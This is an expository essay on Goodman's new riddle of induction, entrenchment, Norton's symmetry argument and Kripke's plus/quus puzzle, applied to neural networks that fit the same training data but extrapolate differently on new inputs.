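# Goodman's new riddle of induction and neural networks that agree on their training data

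## Goodman's riddle and networks that fit the same data

The new riddle of induction is a problem about prediction that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946 and set out at length in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The riddle is that any set of observations fits many patterns, which lead to different predictions about unobserved cases. Goodman's example used emeralds and an invented colour word, "grue". A similar problem arises in machine learning, where two neural networks can give the same answer on every input that engineers used to build and check them, but opposite answers on inputs of a new kind. Whoever has such networks needs to know what each will do with the new inputs and which to trust there, but cannot choose between them using the data on which they agree.

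### Green and grue

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones, since there is no contradiction in supposing that they will not. The past success of such expectations cannot justify them, because using it as a justification assumes that what has worked so far will keep working.

Goodman thought that nobody could answer Hume's question as people usually put it, and that nobody needed to. Speaks (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* that this view rests on a comparison with deduction. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by their agreement with the deductions that people accept. Goodman granted that this is circular but thought the circle a virtuous one. If induction works the same way, the remaining task is to state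 its rules. Logicians have stated the rules of deduction in great detail, but no comparable list exists for induction.

The obvious rule that a generalisation gains support from its instances is too broad, as Goodman noticed before he raised the more serious problem of grue. A thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green", and a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are too.

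Given a fixed future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. If people have examined a thousand emeralds so far and all were green, then all thousand are also grue, because they were examined before t. Speaks compares two arguments from these observations. In the first, emerald 1 is green, emerald 2 is green, and so on to emerald 1,000, so all emeralds are green. The second replaces "green" with "grue" throughout. Both arguments have the same form and true premises about the same stones, but the first conclusion implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

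The problem extends beyond color. Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to things that people examine before t and find green, and to all other things if they are round. Every emerald examined so far is grund, so by the same rule the evidence supports the conclusion that the remaining emeralds are round. With a suitably defined word, a thousand green stones would support any prediction. Either the argument about green is also flawed, and we have to give up induction, or the arguments differ in some relevant way that their form does not show.

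The riddle concerns which patterns anyone may extend. Goodman called the extension of a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones *projection*, and he called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support claims about unobserved cases. Hume worried about whether the future will resemble the past, and Goodman pointed out that "resemble" has no content until someone says in which respects. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, describes the reasoning of machine-learning systems as resting on the assumption that nature is uniform and on a set of canons of inductive inference. The assumption is not enough by itself, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform with respect to grue.

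Grue things need not change colour at t, though the definition is often misread that way. If all emeralds were grue, those examined before t would be green and stay green, and the rest would have been blue all along. Such a world would be odd because people happened to examine the green emeralds first. Goodman corrected the misreading in *Problems and Projects*, and added that a version about stages of things, green before a date and blue after it, raises essentially the same riddle. Some writers who apply the riddle to machine learning use this other version. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), for instance, uses "green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter". Goodman's own version suits a trained network better, because the network does not change at the boundary either and just receives a different kind of input.

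Whether a colour word has a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker takes as basic. Goodman used this point to answer the complaint that "grue" is contrived because it has a date built into it, while "green" is plain. He introduced a partner word, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen, so the definition of "green" is the one that contains a date. They would want to know why emeralds first examined after t should all be bleen when every emerald so far has been grue.

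A little notation makes the symmetry exact. Consider only things that are green or blue. Let c be 0 for green and 1 for blue, let s be 0 for things that someone examines before t and 1 for the rest, and let g be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Then

g = c ⊕ s,

where ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1. Combining a value with s twice restores the original value, so it is equally true that

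c = g ⊕ s.

"Green" and "blue" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen" by the same operation that defines "grue" and "bleen" from "green" and "blue", so neither pair is algebraically more basic. This defeats the proposal to ban from induction all words that refer to a time. If the ban covers only words whose definitions explicitly mention a time, it depends on which language one speaks. If it covers every word that can be defined using a time, it also covers "green".

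The symmetry between the definitions may not extend any further. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but seems to need the date to tell that it is grue. Some philosophers have therefore looked for the difference in the properties themselves, or in the way people apply the words. Goodman looked for it in *entrenchment*, the record of how often people have projected a predicate in the past.

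### What training fixes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To process a photograph, a computer first turns it into a list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network computes weighted sums of these numbers and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer, which produces the output, such as a single score that engineers read as "cat" if it is negative and "dog" if it is positive.

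The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to fit a set of examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with the output yᵢ that the engineers want for it. A *loss* measures how far the network is from giving those outputs:

L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here w stands for all the weights together, f_w is the function that the network computes with those weights, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the desired one. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it,

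w ← w − η∇L(w),

with η a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times. When the outputs match the data well enough, the engineers freeze the weights and run the network on inputs from outside the data.

A trained network's frozen weights determine an output for every possible input. If the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, roughly 10²³⁶, and even a very large training set contains only a tiny fraction. The weights therefore fix a projection as soon as training ends, even if nobody ever runs the network on a new input. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples, so two networks with identical outputs on those examples have identical losses, however much they differ elsewhere. Functions that agree on all observed inputs and differ on some others are *rival projections*, as are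 the networks that compute them. An input on which two rivals differ is a *separating input*.

Engineers check their networks on fresh examples, but they normally take these from the same source as the training examples, the *training distribution*. Rival networks that agree on everything from this source will therefore get the same score. The guarantees of learning theory are also limited to this distribution. Theorems from the 1980s show that, given enough examples, any function from a suitably limited family that fits them all will very probably be right on most further inputs from the same distribution. Aaronson and colleagues give two reasons why these results do not explain modern networks. The family of functions that a large network can compute is much too rich for the number of examples, and the theorems assume that later inputs come from the training distribution, so they do not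 apply to inputs that are *out of distribution*, that is, unlike anything the training distribution yields.

### The top-left pixel

Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle for neural networks with a deliberately trivial example. Engineers train a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs until it does extremely well on the training distribution. The top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. Then someone gives the network a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

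Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The engineers wanted the network to compute x. It may instead have learned to compute x ⊕ y, which equals x when the pixel is red and the opposite of x when it is yellow.

| Image | Found in training? | Output of the rule x | Output of the rule x ⊕ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat |
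| Dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat |

A network with the flipped rule would classify every training image correctly and every image with a yellow pixel incorrectly. Aaronson and colleagues add that a network can represent the two rules almost equally easily, so we cannot dismiss the flipped rule as impossible for it to represent. This case has the same structure as the emeralds. The animal corresponds to the colour, the pixel to examination before t, and the flipped rule to grue.

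As Aaronson and colleagues say, no one expects a practical system to fail in this way. The case is a thought experiment about the limits of the theory. Networks would presumably get the yellow-pixel images right, but the classical theorems cannot explain why. Both rules fit the same data equally well, so something else must favour x. *Inductive bias* is the general name for whatever makes a learning procedure settle on one function rather than another that fits the data equally well.

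Whether x ⊕ y is more complicated than x depends on the parameterization, meaning the way weight settings are matched to functions. Aaronson and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a parameterization in which x ⊕ y is natural to express and x needs the long formula. A learner built that way and trained on the same images would learn x ⊕ y. The objection that x ⊕ y is x with an extra step therefore meets the same answer as the complaint that "grue" mentions a date.

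Such a learner is easy to construct by adding a fixed step to the end of an ordinary network. The step leaves the score alone if the top-left pixel is red and reverses its sign if the pixel is yellow. During training the pixel is always red, so the step does nothing, and the scores, loss and weight updates are exactly those of the ordinary network. If both networks start from the same weights and see the same images in the same order, they finish with the same weights. If the ordinary network then computes x on yellow-pixel images, the altered one computes x ⊕ y. The alteration is as artificial as grue, and no number of red-pixel images would reveal it.

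### How far the analogy carries

Others had connected Goodman's riddle with machine learning before this example. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) used grue to argue that learning theory answers Goodman with Occam's razor, treating the simplest hypothesis that fits the data as the one most likely to lead to the truth. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asked whether networks have found projectible features that humans cannot perceive. He credited Thagard in 1990 and Harman and Kulkarni in 2012 with already seeing that machine learning bears on such questions. Dan Li (2023), in *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, concluded from the riddle that people should design data categories that agree with what they already know about the subject. Aaronson and colleagues answer the riddle with a theorem about functions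 that depend on few input features.

The analogy holds for evidence. Another thousand green emeralds examined before t would support both hypotheses equally, and another million red-pixel photographs would fit x and x ⊕ y equally well. Accuracy on more data of the same kind is therefore no reason to prefer one rival to another.

The analogy with Goodman's riddle weakens because anyone with a copy of a network can test it on new inputs today, whereas the only way to learn which hypothesis is true of emeralds first examined after t is to wait. If someone recolours one pixel of a cat photograph and feeds it in, the output shows which of the two rules the network follows on that image. Running the network does not show what it *ought* to do, though. With cats and dogs, a person can settle that by looking at the photograph. When networks predict how a protein folds, there may be nobody who knows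 the answer in advance. If two of them disagree, their owner is then in the same position as someone before t choosing between Goodman's hypotheses.

Goodman chose the date t and told his readers what it was. In a set of photographs, any feature that never varied can take the place of t, such as the color of one pixel, the make of the camera, or the season in which the pictures were taken. So can a combination of features that varied separately but never occurred together. No one has a list of these, and an engineer will test the effect of a yellow pixel only after thinking of it. In one respect, though, a network has less freedom than a speaker of English, because it can respond only to what its input contains. Nobody can tell by looking at a stone whether it was examined before t, so a classifier that receives pixels and no date cannot follow a rule about dates unless the date leaves some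 trace in the picture. For this reason, Aaronson and colleagues make time one of the inputs when they model the emeralds.

Vocabulary is the hardest part of Goodman's riddle to apply to neural networks. The symmetry between green and grue is a symmetry between two languages, and Goodman could ask which words people had used. A network has no stated vocabulary, only lists of numbers, and none of its weights is labeled "cat" or "top-left pixel". People supply much of the vocabulary when they name the outputs and choose which measured quantities the system receives. Lim (2020), in *Philosophy through Machine Learning*, uses the second of these choices, known as feature engineering, to teach students the riddle. Goodman (1984) wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" in addition to certain formal relations among its statements, and that a system of categories is neither true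 nor false. For a network, people do much of the categorization before training begins, perhaps without thinking of their decisions as inductive.

Describing an image by its pixels is also a choice of this kind. Suppose that an image consists of two numbers, a and b. It can also be stored without loss as their sum, p = a + b, and their difference, q = a − b. A rule that uses only a has one input when the image is stored as a and b but two when it is stored as p and q, because a = (p + q)/2, while a rule that uses only the sum has two inputs in the first coding and one in the second. Anyone who prefers the rule with fewer inputs will therefore choose differently depending on how the image was stored. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates in which data arrive may be arbitrary, and that the first layer of a modern network often mixes them anyway. This is *language dependence*,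 the possibility that a ranking of hypotheses reverses when the basic vocabulary or coding changes, and it affects networks as well as hypotheses about emeralds. Goodman's remedy was to consult the past use of words, which is not possible for a network because it has no words.

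## Entrenchment, Goodman's test for a good projection

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman gives a procedure for choosing between hypotheses that fit the same observations. It takes into account which cases people have examined and which predicates they have used in earlier predictions. The procedure deals with hypotheses of the form "all A are B". In "all emeralds are green", "emerald" is the antecedent predicate and "green" is the consequent predicate.

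### The rule

The first stage uses only the evidence. For "all emeralds are green", an examined green emerald is a positive case, an examined emerald of another colour is a negative case, and an unexamined emerald is an undetermined case. A hypothesis is *supported* if it has positive cases, *violated* if it has negative cases, and *exhausted* if it has no undetermined cases. Goodman discarded every hypothesis that is unsupported, violated or exhausted. This rules out "all emeralds are red", because the green emeralds violate it. It also rules out "all the coins in this pocket are silver" once someone has examined every coin, because the hypothesis then makes no predictions.

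"All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both survive this stage, so Goodman turned to the history of their predicates. People *actually project* a hypothesis when they adopt it while it has some positive cases, no known negative ones and some undetermined ones. Philosophers have often written "all emeralds are grue" without projecting it, because they didn't expect anyone to find a blue emerald. A projection counts even if the hypothesis later turns out to be false. The more often people have projected a predicate, the better entrenched it is.

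*Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) emphasises that the record of past projections belongs to the class of things a predicate applies to. If the French word *vert* applies to the same things as "green", every projection French speakers have made with *vert* adds to the entrenchment of "green". A newly invented synonym is therefore as well entrenched as the word it replaces.

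The last stage compares hypotheses that conflict, meaning that they assign the same thing predicates that do not both apply to it. The first edition of the book had several rules for this comparison. In 1970 Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler replaced them with one, which later editions adopted. One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if one of its two predicates has a much longer record than its counterpart and the other has a record at least as good. A hypothesis *overrides* a rival if the two conflict, it is the better entrenched, and it does not conflict with any still better entrenched hypothesis. The last condition prevents a hypothesis that has itself lost such a comparison from eliminating others.

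A hypothesis that survives the first stage is projectible if all its surviving rivals are overridden, and unprojectible if it is overridden itself. If it conflicts with a rival and neither is overridden, both are *nonprojectible*, and the rule selects neither.

The table applies the rule to emeralds at a time before t. An "emeruby", another of Goodman's inventions, is an emerald if someone examines it before t, and a ruby otherwise.

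| Hypothesis | State of the evidence | Record of the predicates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | supported, unviolated, unexhausted | long for both | projectible |
| All emeralds are grue | supported, unviolated, unexhausted | long for "emerald", none for "grue" | "all emeralds are green" overrides it |
| All emeralds are red | violated | irrelevant | discarded at the first stage |
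| All emerubies are green | supported, unviolated, unexhausted | none for "emeruby", long for "green" | "all rubies are red" overrides it |

The odd word in the last row is in the antecedent. Every emeruby examined so far has been a green emerald, so the hypothesis has as much support as the one about emeralds, but it implies that rubies first examined after t will be green. "All rubies are red" has a much better entrenched antecedent and an equally well entrenched consequent.

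The rule does not exclude a hypothesis just because its predicates are unfamiliar. Let "emeruby" mean an emerald examined before t or a ruby not examined before t, and let "gred" mean green if examined before t and red otherwise. Nobody has projected either predicate, but "All emerubies are gred" implies only that rubies not examined before t are red, beyond what it says about examined cases. No well-entrenched hypothesis conflicts with it, so the rule does not exclude it.

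### Predicates without a record

Goodman held that a predicate can inherit entrenchment as well as earn it through its own past use, so a new predicate can still have some. He explained this with a stack of bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several of the bags, finds that each contained marbles of a single colour, though the colour varied from bag to bag, and then draws one red marble from another bag in the stack. "All the marbles in this bag are red" has only one positive case, but the earlier bags give it further support through the hypothesis that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour.

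Goodman called a hypothesis of this second kind an *overhypothesis*. Its predicates apply to classes of things: "bagful in the stack" applies to the class of marbles in the new bag, and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things. A predicate that applies to the whole extension of another, taken as a class, is its *parent*, and a predicate inherits entrenchment from its parents. When two predicates have earned roughly equal entrenchment, inherited entrenchment can show which is better entrenched. The single marble is the evidence for the colour of the others in the new bag, and the overhypothesis determines how strong that evidence is. The overhypothesis must also pass the same test as any other hypothesis, with the other bags as its evidence.

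Gallium, which chemists discovered in 1875, shows how a new scientific term can inherit entrenchment. Nobody had projected "gallium" before, and few people had probably predicted that anything would melt at about 30 °C, as gallium does. Suppose a chemist has melted one or two samples and wants to know whether the rest melt at the same temperature. "All gallium melts at about 30 °C" has the overhypothesis that every pure metal is uniform in melting point. Lead, tin, silver and many other metals support it. "Gallium" inherits entrenchment from "pure metal", and "melts at about 30 °C" inherits it from "uniform in melting point".

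On a grue-like rival hypothesis, gallium melts at 30 °C if examined before t and at 60 °C otherwise. Its consequent has no record of past projection either, and it cannot inherit one from "uniform in melting point", because the things it applies to do not share a melting point. The chemist's hypothesis therefore overrides it. Another rival uses "gallead", which applies to gallium examined before t and to lead not examined by then. "All gallead melts at about 30 °C" fits the samples just as well, but is rejected because it conflicts with the established melting point of lead, 327 °C. When physicists later began to describe gallium as the element with atomic number 31, the new description immediately acquired the whole record of "gallium" because it had the same extension.

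Scientists often generalise from very few cases, and overhypotheses explain how this can be reasonable. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, cites two examples. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron on a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff based his rules about the composition of DNA on nine kinds of organism. Hatef considers the explanation that such inferences are reliable when the population is uniform in the relevant property, but objects that this assumes we already know which groupings are natural, which is the problem the riddle raises. Goodman's version assumes less because it treats the uniformity as a further hypothesis with its own evidence, though the rule that admits this hypothesis still depends on the past use of predicates.

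### What the rule claims to justify

Goodman claimed only that his rule fits the inductions people accept, though most readers also want a reason to expect its predictions to be true. He thought there was nothing more to claim for it, or for the rules of deduction. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* credits him with describing this method, which philosophers later named "reflective equilibrium".

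Dorst distinguishes identifying which inductions are acceptable from explaining why they deserve acceptance. Goodman thought that doing the first properly leaves nothing more to explain, but he wanted the criterion to be informative. The rule "Valid inductions are those that use projectible predicates" would fit practice perfectly, but nobody could apply it without already knowing which inductions are valid.

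On this view, a hypothesis can be projectible and false. *On the Use of Pseudo-Empirical Induction in Mathematics* (MacCartney, 1990), which applies Goodman's idea of justification to conjectures about numbers, gives an example. Every prime number except 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that, for all the small limits he considered, more of the primes up to that limit left a remainder of 2, and he conjectured that this might always be so. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often, and Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found the first change in 1976, at 608,981,813,029. The conjecture held for every limit before that, which gave it hundreds of billions of positive cases. A rival hypothesis that remainder 2 leads up to 608,981,813,028, but not always after that, would have been true, though it would have looked as contrived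 as grue.

Goodman argued that criteria for good inductions that seem more natural than entrenchment still rely on it implicitly. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that a single picture can represent green, since one pigment is enough, whereas a picture of grue needs green for the time before t and blue for the time after. Goodman replied that an artist could represent grue in one picture with black and white cross-hatching. Anyone who rejects cross-hatching as an abnormal way to represent a colour is appealing to the ways of representing that people are used to, and therefore to entrenchment.

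Dorst extends this reply to a proposal that Frank Jackson made in 1975. Jackson asked whether the examined things would still have had the property if nobody had examined them. The emeralds would still have been green, but not grue. Philosophers usually judge such claims by imagining the situation most like the actual one, except that nobody examined the stones. A speaker who grew up with "grue" could count a situation in which the stones are blue as more similar, and preferring our standard of similarity then looks like another custom. This reply works against anyone who agrees that similarity is a matter of custom. A philosopher who thinks that some things really are more alike than others, regardless of custom, can reject it, and Dorst leaves open whether Goodman is right.

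### Objections to the record

The most common complaint is that the record of past projections is a historical accident. Goodman accepted this, and wrote of "chance choices sanctified by habit". Asked why the right predicates should happen to be the entrenched ones, he answered that they became right by becoming entrenched, so there is no lucky coincidence to explain. Hatef points out that whether an induction is proper then depends on the language in which someone makes it, so a community that had always projected "grue" would be following the rule correctly when it predicted blue emeralds. That community and ours cannot both be right about an emerald first examined after t, and nothing in the two records indicates which of them will be. Entrenchment can therefore organise the judgements of people who share a history, but it cannot show an outsider that those judgements are reliable, a demand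 Goodman would have dismissed as Hume's question again.

Goodman's rule favours old predicates, but he insisted that useful new ones such as "conducts electricity" and "is radioactive" must not be excluded for being new. The rule removes particular hypotheses, not predicates, and only when they conflict with better-entrenched hypotheses. A single negative case still removes a hypothesis at the first stage, however well entrenched its predicates are. The rule is still somewhat conservative, because when a new hypothesis and an old one fit all the observations so far but make different predictions about the rest, it favours the old one until someone finds a case that separates them. In the example of the primes, finding such a case took more than a century.

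Dorst's own objection is that nobody can interpret the record of past projections without first solving the riddle. To count the projections of the class of green things, we have to know that past speakers used "green" for that class. A child learns the word from a Christmas tree, a patch of grass and perhaps an emerald, and before t all of these are also grue. Everything people have done with "green" is consistent with its having meant grue all along, so the record could equally be a record of projecting grue. Dorst connects this with Saul Kripke's puzzle about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. Anyone who believes that words pick out natural classes has a reply, but Goodman rejected the idea of such classes, so the objection is most serious for him.

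Goodman's riddle also applies to the entrenchment rule itself. Dorst defines a hypothesis as "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the date is before 2020, or unprojectible and the date is later. Before 2020, the evidence that well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible equally supported the claim that they are protoprojectible. Using entrenchment to choose between the two claims would assume the rule in order to defend it. The rule therefore cannot justify its own future use, though Dorst does not consider this a crippling problem, and the circularity is no worse than what Goodman had already accepted.

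Other critics asked whether the rule gives the results Goodman wanted. Suppose naturalists have examined many ravens, all black and none in the Arctic, and many Arctic animals, all white and none of them ravens. "All ravens are black" and "all Arctic animals are white" give conflicting predictions for any raven in the Arctic. All four predicates are well entrenched, so neither hypothesis overrides the other and the rule supports neither, even for ravens in Spain. If such rivals are easy to find or construct, they will block many ordinary predictions.

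In a series of papers from 1974 to 1982, Andrzej Zabludowski raised objections of this kind, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied to them. The dispute bears more on the exact formulation of entrenchment than on the idea itself, because on Goodman's account of justification, a successful counterexample is a reason to amend the rule, as he, Schwartz and Scheffler had already done. It does show that "prefer the better-entrenched predicate" can't be applied until someone specifies which hypotheses conflict, and that this is hard to specify correctly.

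### Norton's argument from symmetry

In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004), John Norton questions whether Goodman's riddle needs a special solution. The riddle's novelty lies in the claim that no account of induction can favour green over grue, or the reverse, because their definitions mirror each other. Norton replies that if this symmetry is complete, the two don't differ and there is no choice to make. If it is incomplete, the facts that break it can guide the choice.

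Norton argues that if someone rewrote all of science in grue-like terms, with an exact counterpart for every statement, the two versions would describe the same facts in different notation. In a familiar case from physics, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the motions, which depend only on differences in potential.

In his example for colour, all lengths and durations double and all masses halve at t. He leaves out gravity, which would make the change detectable. The frequency of light halves, so an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz before t reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz afterwards. Every clock, prism and colour chart changes in step, so no measurement can detect the difference. "Emeralds stay green" and "emeralds turn infrared" are then the same claim in different units, and it does no harm if the evidence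 supports both equally.

Symmetry that complete is very hard to arrange. Norton imagines emeralds carved in the shape of hands, where all those examined so far are right hands. He defines "reft-handed" as right-handed if examined before t and left-handed otherwise. A glove that fits an examined reft-handed emerald will not fit an unexamined one, which breaks the symmetry. To rule out this test, he has to put each emerald in a separate space that nothing can leave. There is then no fact about whether two emeralds have the same handedness, so "all are right-handed" and "all are reft-handed" make the same claim, that no emerald is a sphere, the only other shape he allows.

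Norton says that in ordinary circumstances there are facts like the one about the glove. Gems of the same type generally have the same colour, which supports projecting green, and no similar fact supports projecting grue. A defender of Goodman can object that every type of gem examined so far has been just as uniform in its grue-like colour, so the fact about gems already assumes the ordinary vocabulary. Norton answers that the defender must then give a grue-like version of whatever supports the fact about gems, and so on until all of science has one, at which point the difference disappears.

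This is a good reply to the claim that every account of induction must fail. Norton does not claim that it identifies the account that succeeds, and he traces the fact about gems back to further inductions in gemology and chemistry. The reply offers an alternative to entrenchment, in which facts about the subject matter select the projection and the history of words is at most a sign of those facts. It also clarifies what counts as a real disagreement between neural networks. Two networks that receive the same image in different codings and always return the same answer differ only in notation. If two networks return different answers to even one input, the disagreement is real, and facts about the image may show which answer is right.

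### The yardstick

Anything that is to do for neural networks what entrenchment does for predicates has to stand comparison with it on these points:

- It compares rivals. Entrenchment decides between hypotheses that fit the same evidence and conflict elsewhere, and it has nothing against a strange hypothesis that conflicts with nothing.
- A predicate earns its entrenchment from a record of actual projections, so its standing does not depend on its form or definition.
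- The record attaches to an extension, and rewording a predicate or translating it into another language makes no difference.
- A new predicate can inherit entrenchment from parents that have a record of their own.
- Entrenchment can change as people project new predicates and abandon old ones.
- Goodman claimed that the test justifies the projections it selects, in the only sense he recognised, which is agreement with accepted practice.

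## Deciding which question is being asked of a network

Goodman's rule is for choosing between hypotheses already stated in words. A trained network doesn't come with a stated hypothesis, so its owner has to ask which extrapolation it embodies. That question combines four others, which require different evidence.

Suppose engineers train two small networks to add. Each takes two eight-bit whole numbers (0 to 255) and returns a third number. Both numbers are below 57 in every training example, and both networks learn to get every example right. But for 68 and 57, the first network returns 125 and the second returns 5.

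| Question | What it is about | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which function will training select? | the training procedure, before the weights exist | repeated training runs, or a theory of the procedure |
| What does this network output on inputs nobody has tried? | one set of frozen weights | running the network on those inputs |
| Which rule, if any, does it follow? | the relation between a network and a rule | a matter of dispute |
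| Which rival deserves belief? | the subject matter | facts about numbers, animals or proteins |

Running the second network shows that it returns 5 for 68 and 57, but not how often the same training procedure would produce such a network. With other random starting weights, the engineers might have got a network that behaves like the first. The outputs also don't show which answer to believe. This is easy to overlook with addition because we already know that 125 is right.

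People often say that a network "has learned to add" after it passes a test. They may mean that training tends to produce networks that can add, that this network will return correct sums for numbers outside the test, that it follows the rule for addition, or that its answers deserve trust. The test supports these claims to very different degrees.

### Running every input

One reply is that nothing is left to decide, because the frozen weights already fix every output. Anyone who wants to know how a network extrapolates can run it and see.

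This is correct for the two small networks. Two numbers from 0 to 255 make 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, and a computer that runs a thousand pairs a second can run them all in just over a minute, producing a complete table of the network's function. In Goodman's terms, every hypothesis about its outputs is then either violated or exhausted. The two networks agree on the 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. If the second returns 5 everywhere else, they differ on the other 62,287.

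The table has to be complete, though. The outputs need nine binary digits, so each can take 512 values. If a tester leaves out 100 pairs, 512¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10²⁷¹) still fit everything the tester has seen.

For most networks nobody can complete the table. A common input format for image classifiers is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. Each picture therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and there are 256¹⁵⁰˒⁵²⁸ possible pictures, or about 10³⁶²˒⁵⁰⁷. A machine that ran the network on 10¹⁸ pictures a second for ten billion years would get through about 3 × 10³⁵ of them. Almost all of the possible pictures are coloured noise, which the network's owner may not care about, but nobody can list all the ones that look like photographs either. The network would return a definite output for every picture, but no one will ever check more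 than a tiny fraction of these outputs.

Even a complete table leaves something to convention. Computers represent binary digits as high and low voltages, and people decide which of the two counts as 1. Suppose that the first network's table shows addition under one convention. Under the opposite convention an input x reads as x′ = 255 − x, y reads as y′ = 255 − y, and the output reads as

511 − (x + y) = x′ + y′ + 1.

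The same table now shows a network that adds its inputs and then adds 1. The two readings differ only in notation, like Norton's rewritten physics, and either works if used consistently. But whether the network adds depends on how we read it as well as on the network itself.

### The network in place of the emerald

Someone who has run a network on only some inputs has to project from those results to the rest. Suppose a tester shows a network 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, and it labels them all correctly. The tester concludes that it labels every such photograph correctly. A rival hypothesis is that it labels photographs correctly if it receives them before some future time t, and incorrectly otherwise. All 10,000 results support both hypotheses. The network takes the place of the emerald in Goodman's riddle, and "labels correctly" that of "green".

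The rival can be true even if the network cannot detect whether anyone has run a photograph before. The network's table is the same before and after the test, and the rival would be true if the tester had happened to pick only photographs that the network gets right. Picking at random makes this coincidence unlikely and lets the tester bound the error rate, but only for photographs from the same source. A more worrying rival replaces t with a feature that all the tested photographs share, like the red pixel.

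Entrenchment favours the tester's hypothesis, since people have often projected correct performance from tried cases to untried ones. Much of that record comes from human pupils and from machines designed to carry out a known procedure. Trained networks have a worse record when the new cases differ from the old. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, report that models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the trained length and collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six published remedies they tried extended the range, some considerably, but the models still collapsed beyond it. Similarly, according to *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a network trained on lists of up to 20 items can be expected to fail at 20,000 items or sooner. The overhypothesis that passing a test on short inputs goes with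 success on long ones therefore has many negative cases.

### Plus and quus

The second of the small networks computes a function that Saul Kripke invented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes as the most widely discussed commentary on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Kripke named the function "quus":

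x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57,
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now answers "125" to "68 + 57". A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on all her past sums but gives 5 for this one, so to stay faithful to her own meaning she should answer "5". The sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that her memory and arithmetic are perfect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, and that also settles how she *ought* to answer in new cases.

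*On Kripke’s and Goodman’s Uses of ‘Grue’* (1993) distinguishes Goodman's question from Kripke's. Goodman asked why nobody predicts that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke asked who is to say that a speaker did not mean grue by "green". For a network, Goodman's question is about its outputs on inputs it has not been tried on, and Kripke's is about which rule it follows.

The speaker might answer that her procedure for adding two numbers was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that a heap made from two others gives 5 if either of them had 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule for "count" in the same way. The same reply applies to appeals to a network's internal steps, to the extent that somebody has to interpret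 those steps.

A stronger answer appeals to *dispositions*, meaning what a thing would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On this view, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This answer works better for networks than for people, because anyone who doubts whether a network computes plus or quus can copy it and run the copy on 68 and 57.

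Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. He defined "skaddition" as addition for all numbers small enough for a person to have any disposition to add them, and 5 for the rest. No answer a person could give would distinguish skaddition from addition. Defenders of the dispositional view say that she would give the sum if she had a longer life and a larger brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, and that we can't assume she would carry out her intention to add, because the sceptic questions whether she has that intention.

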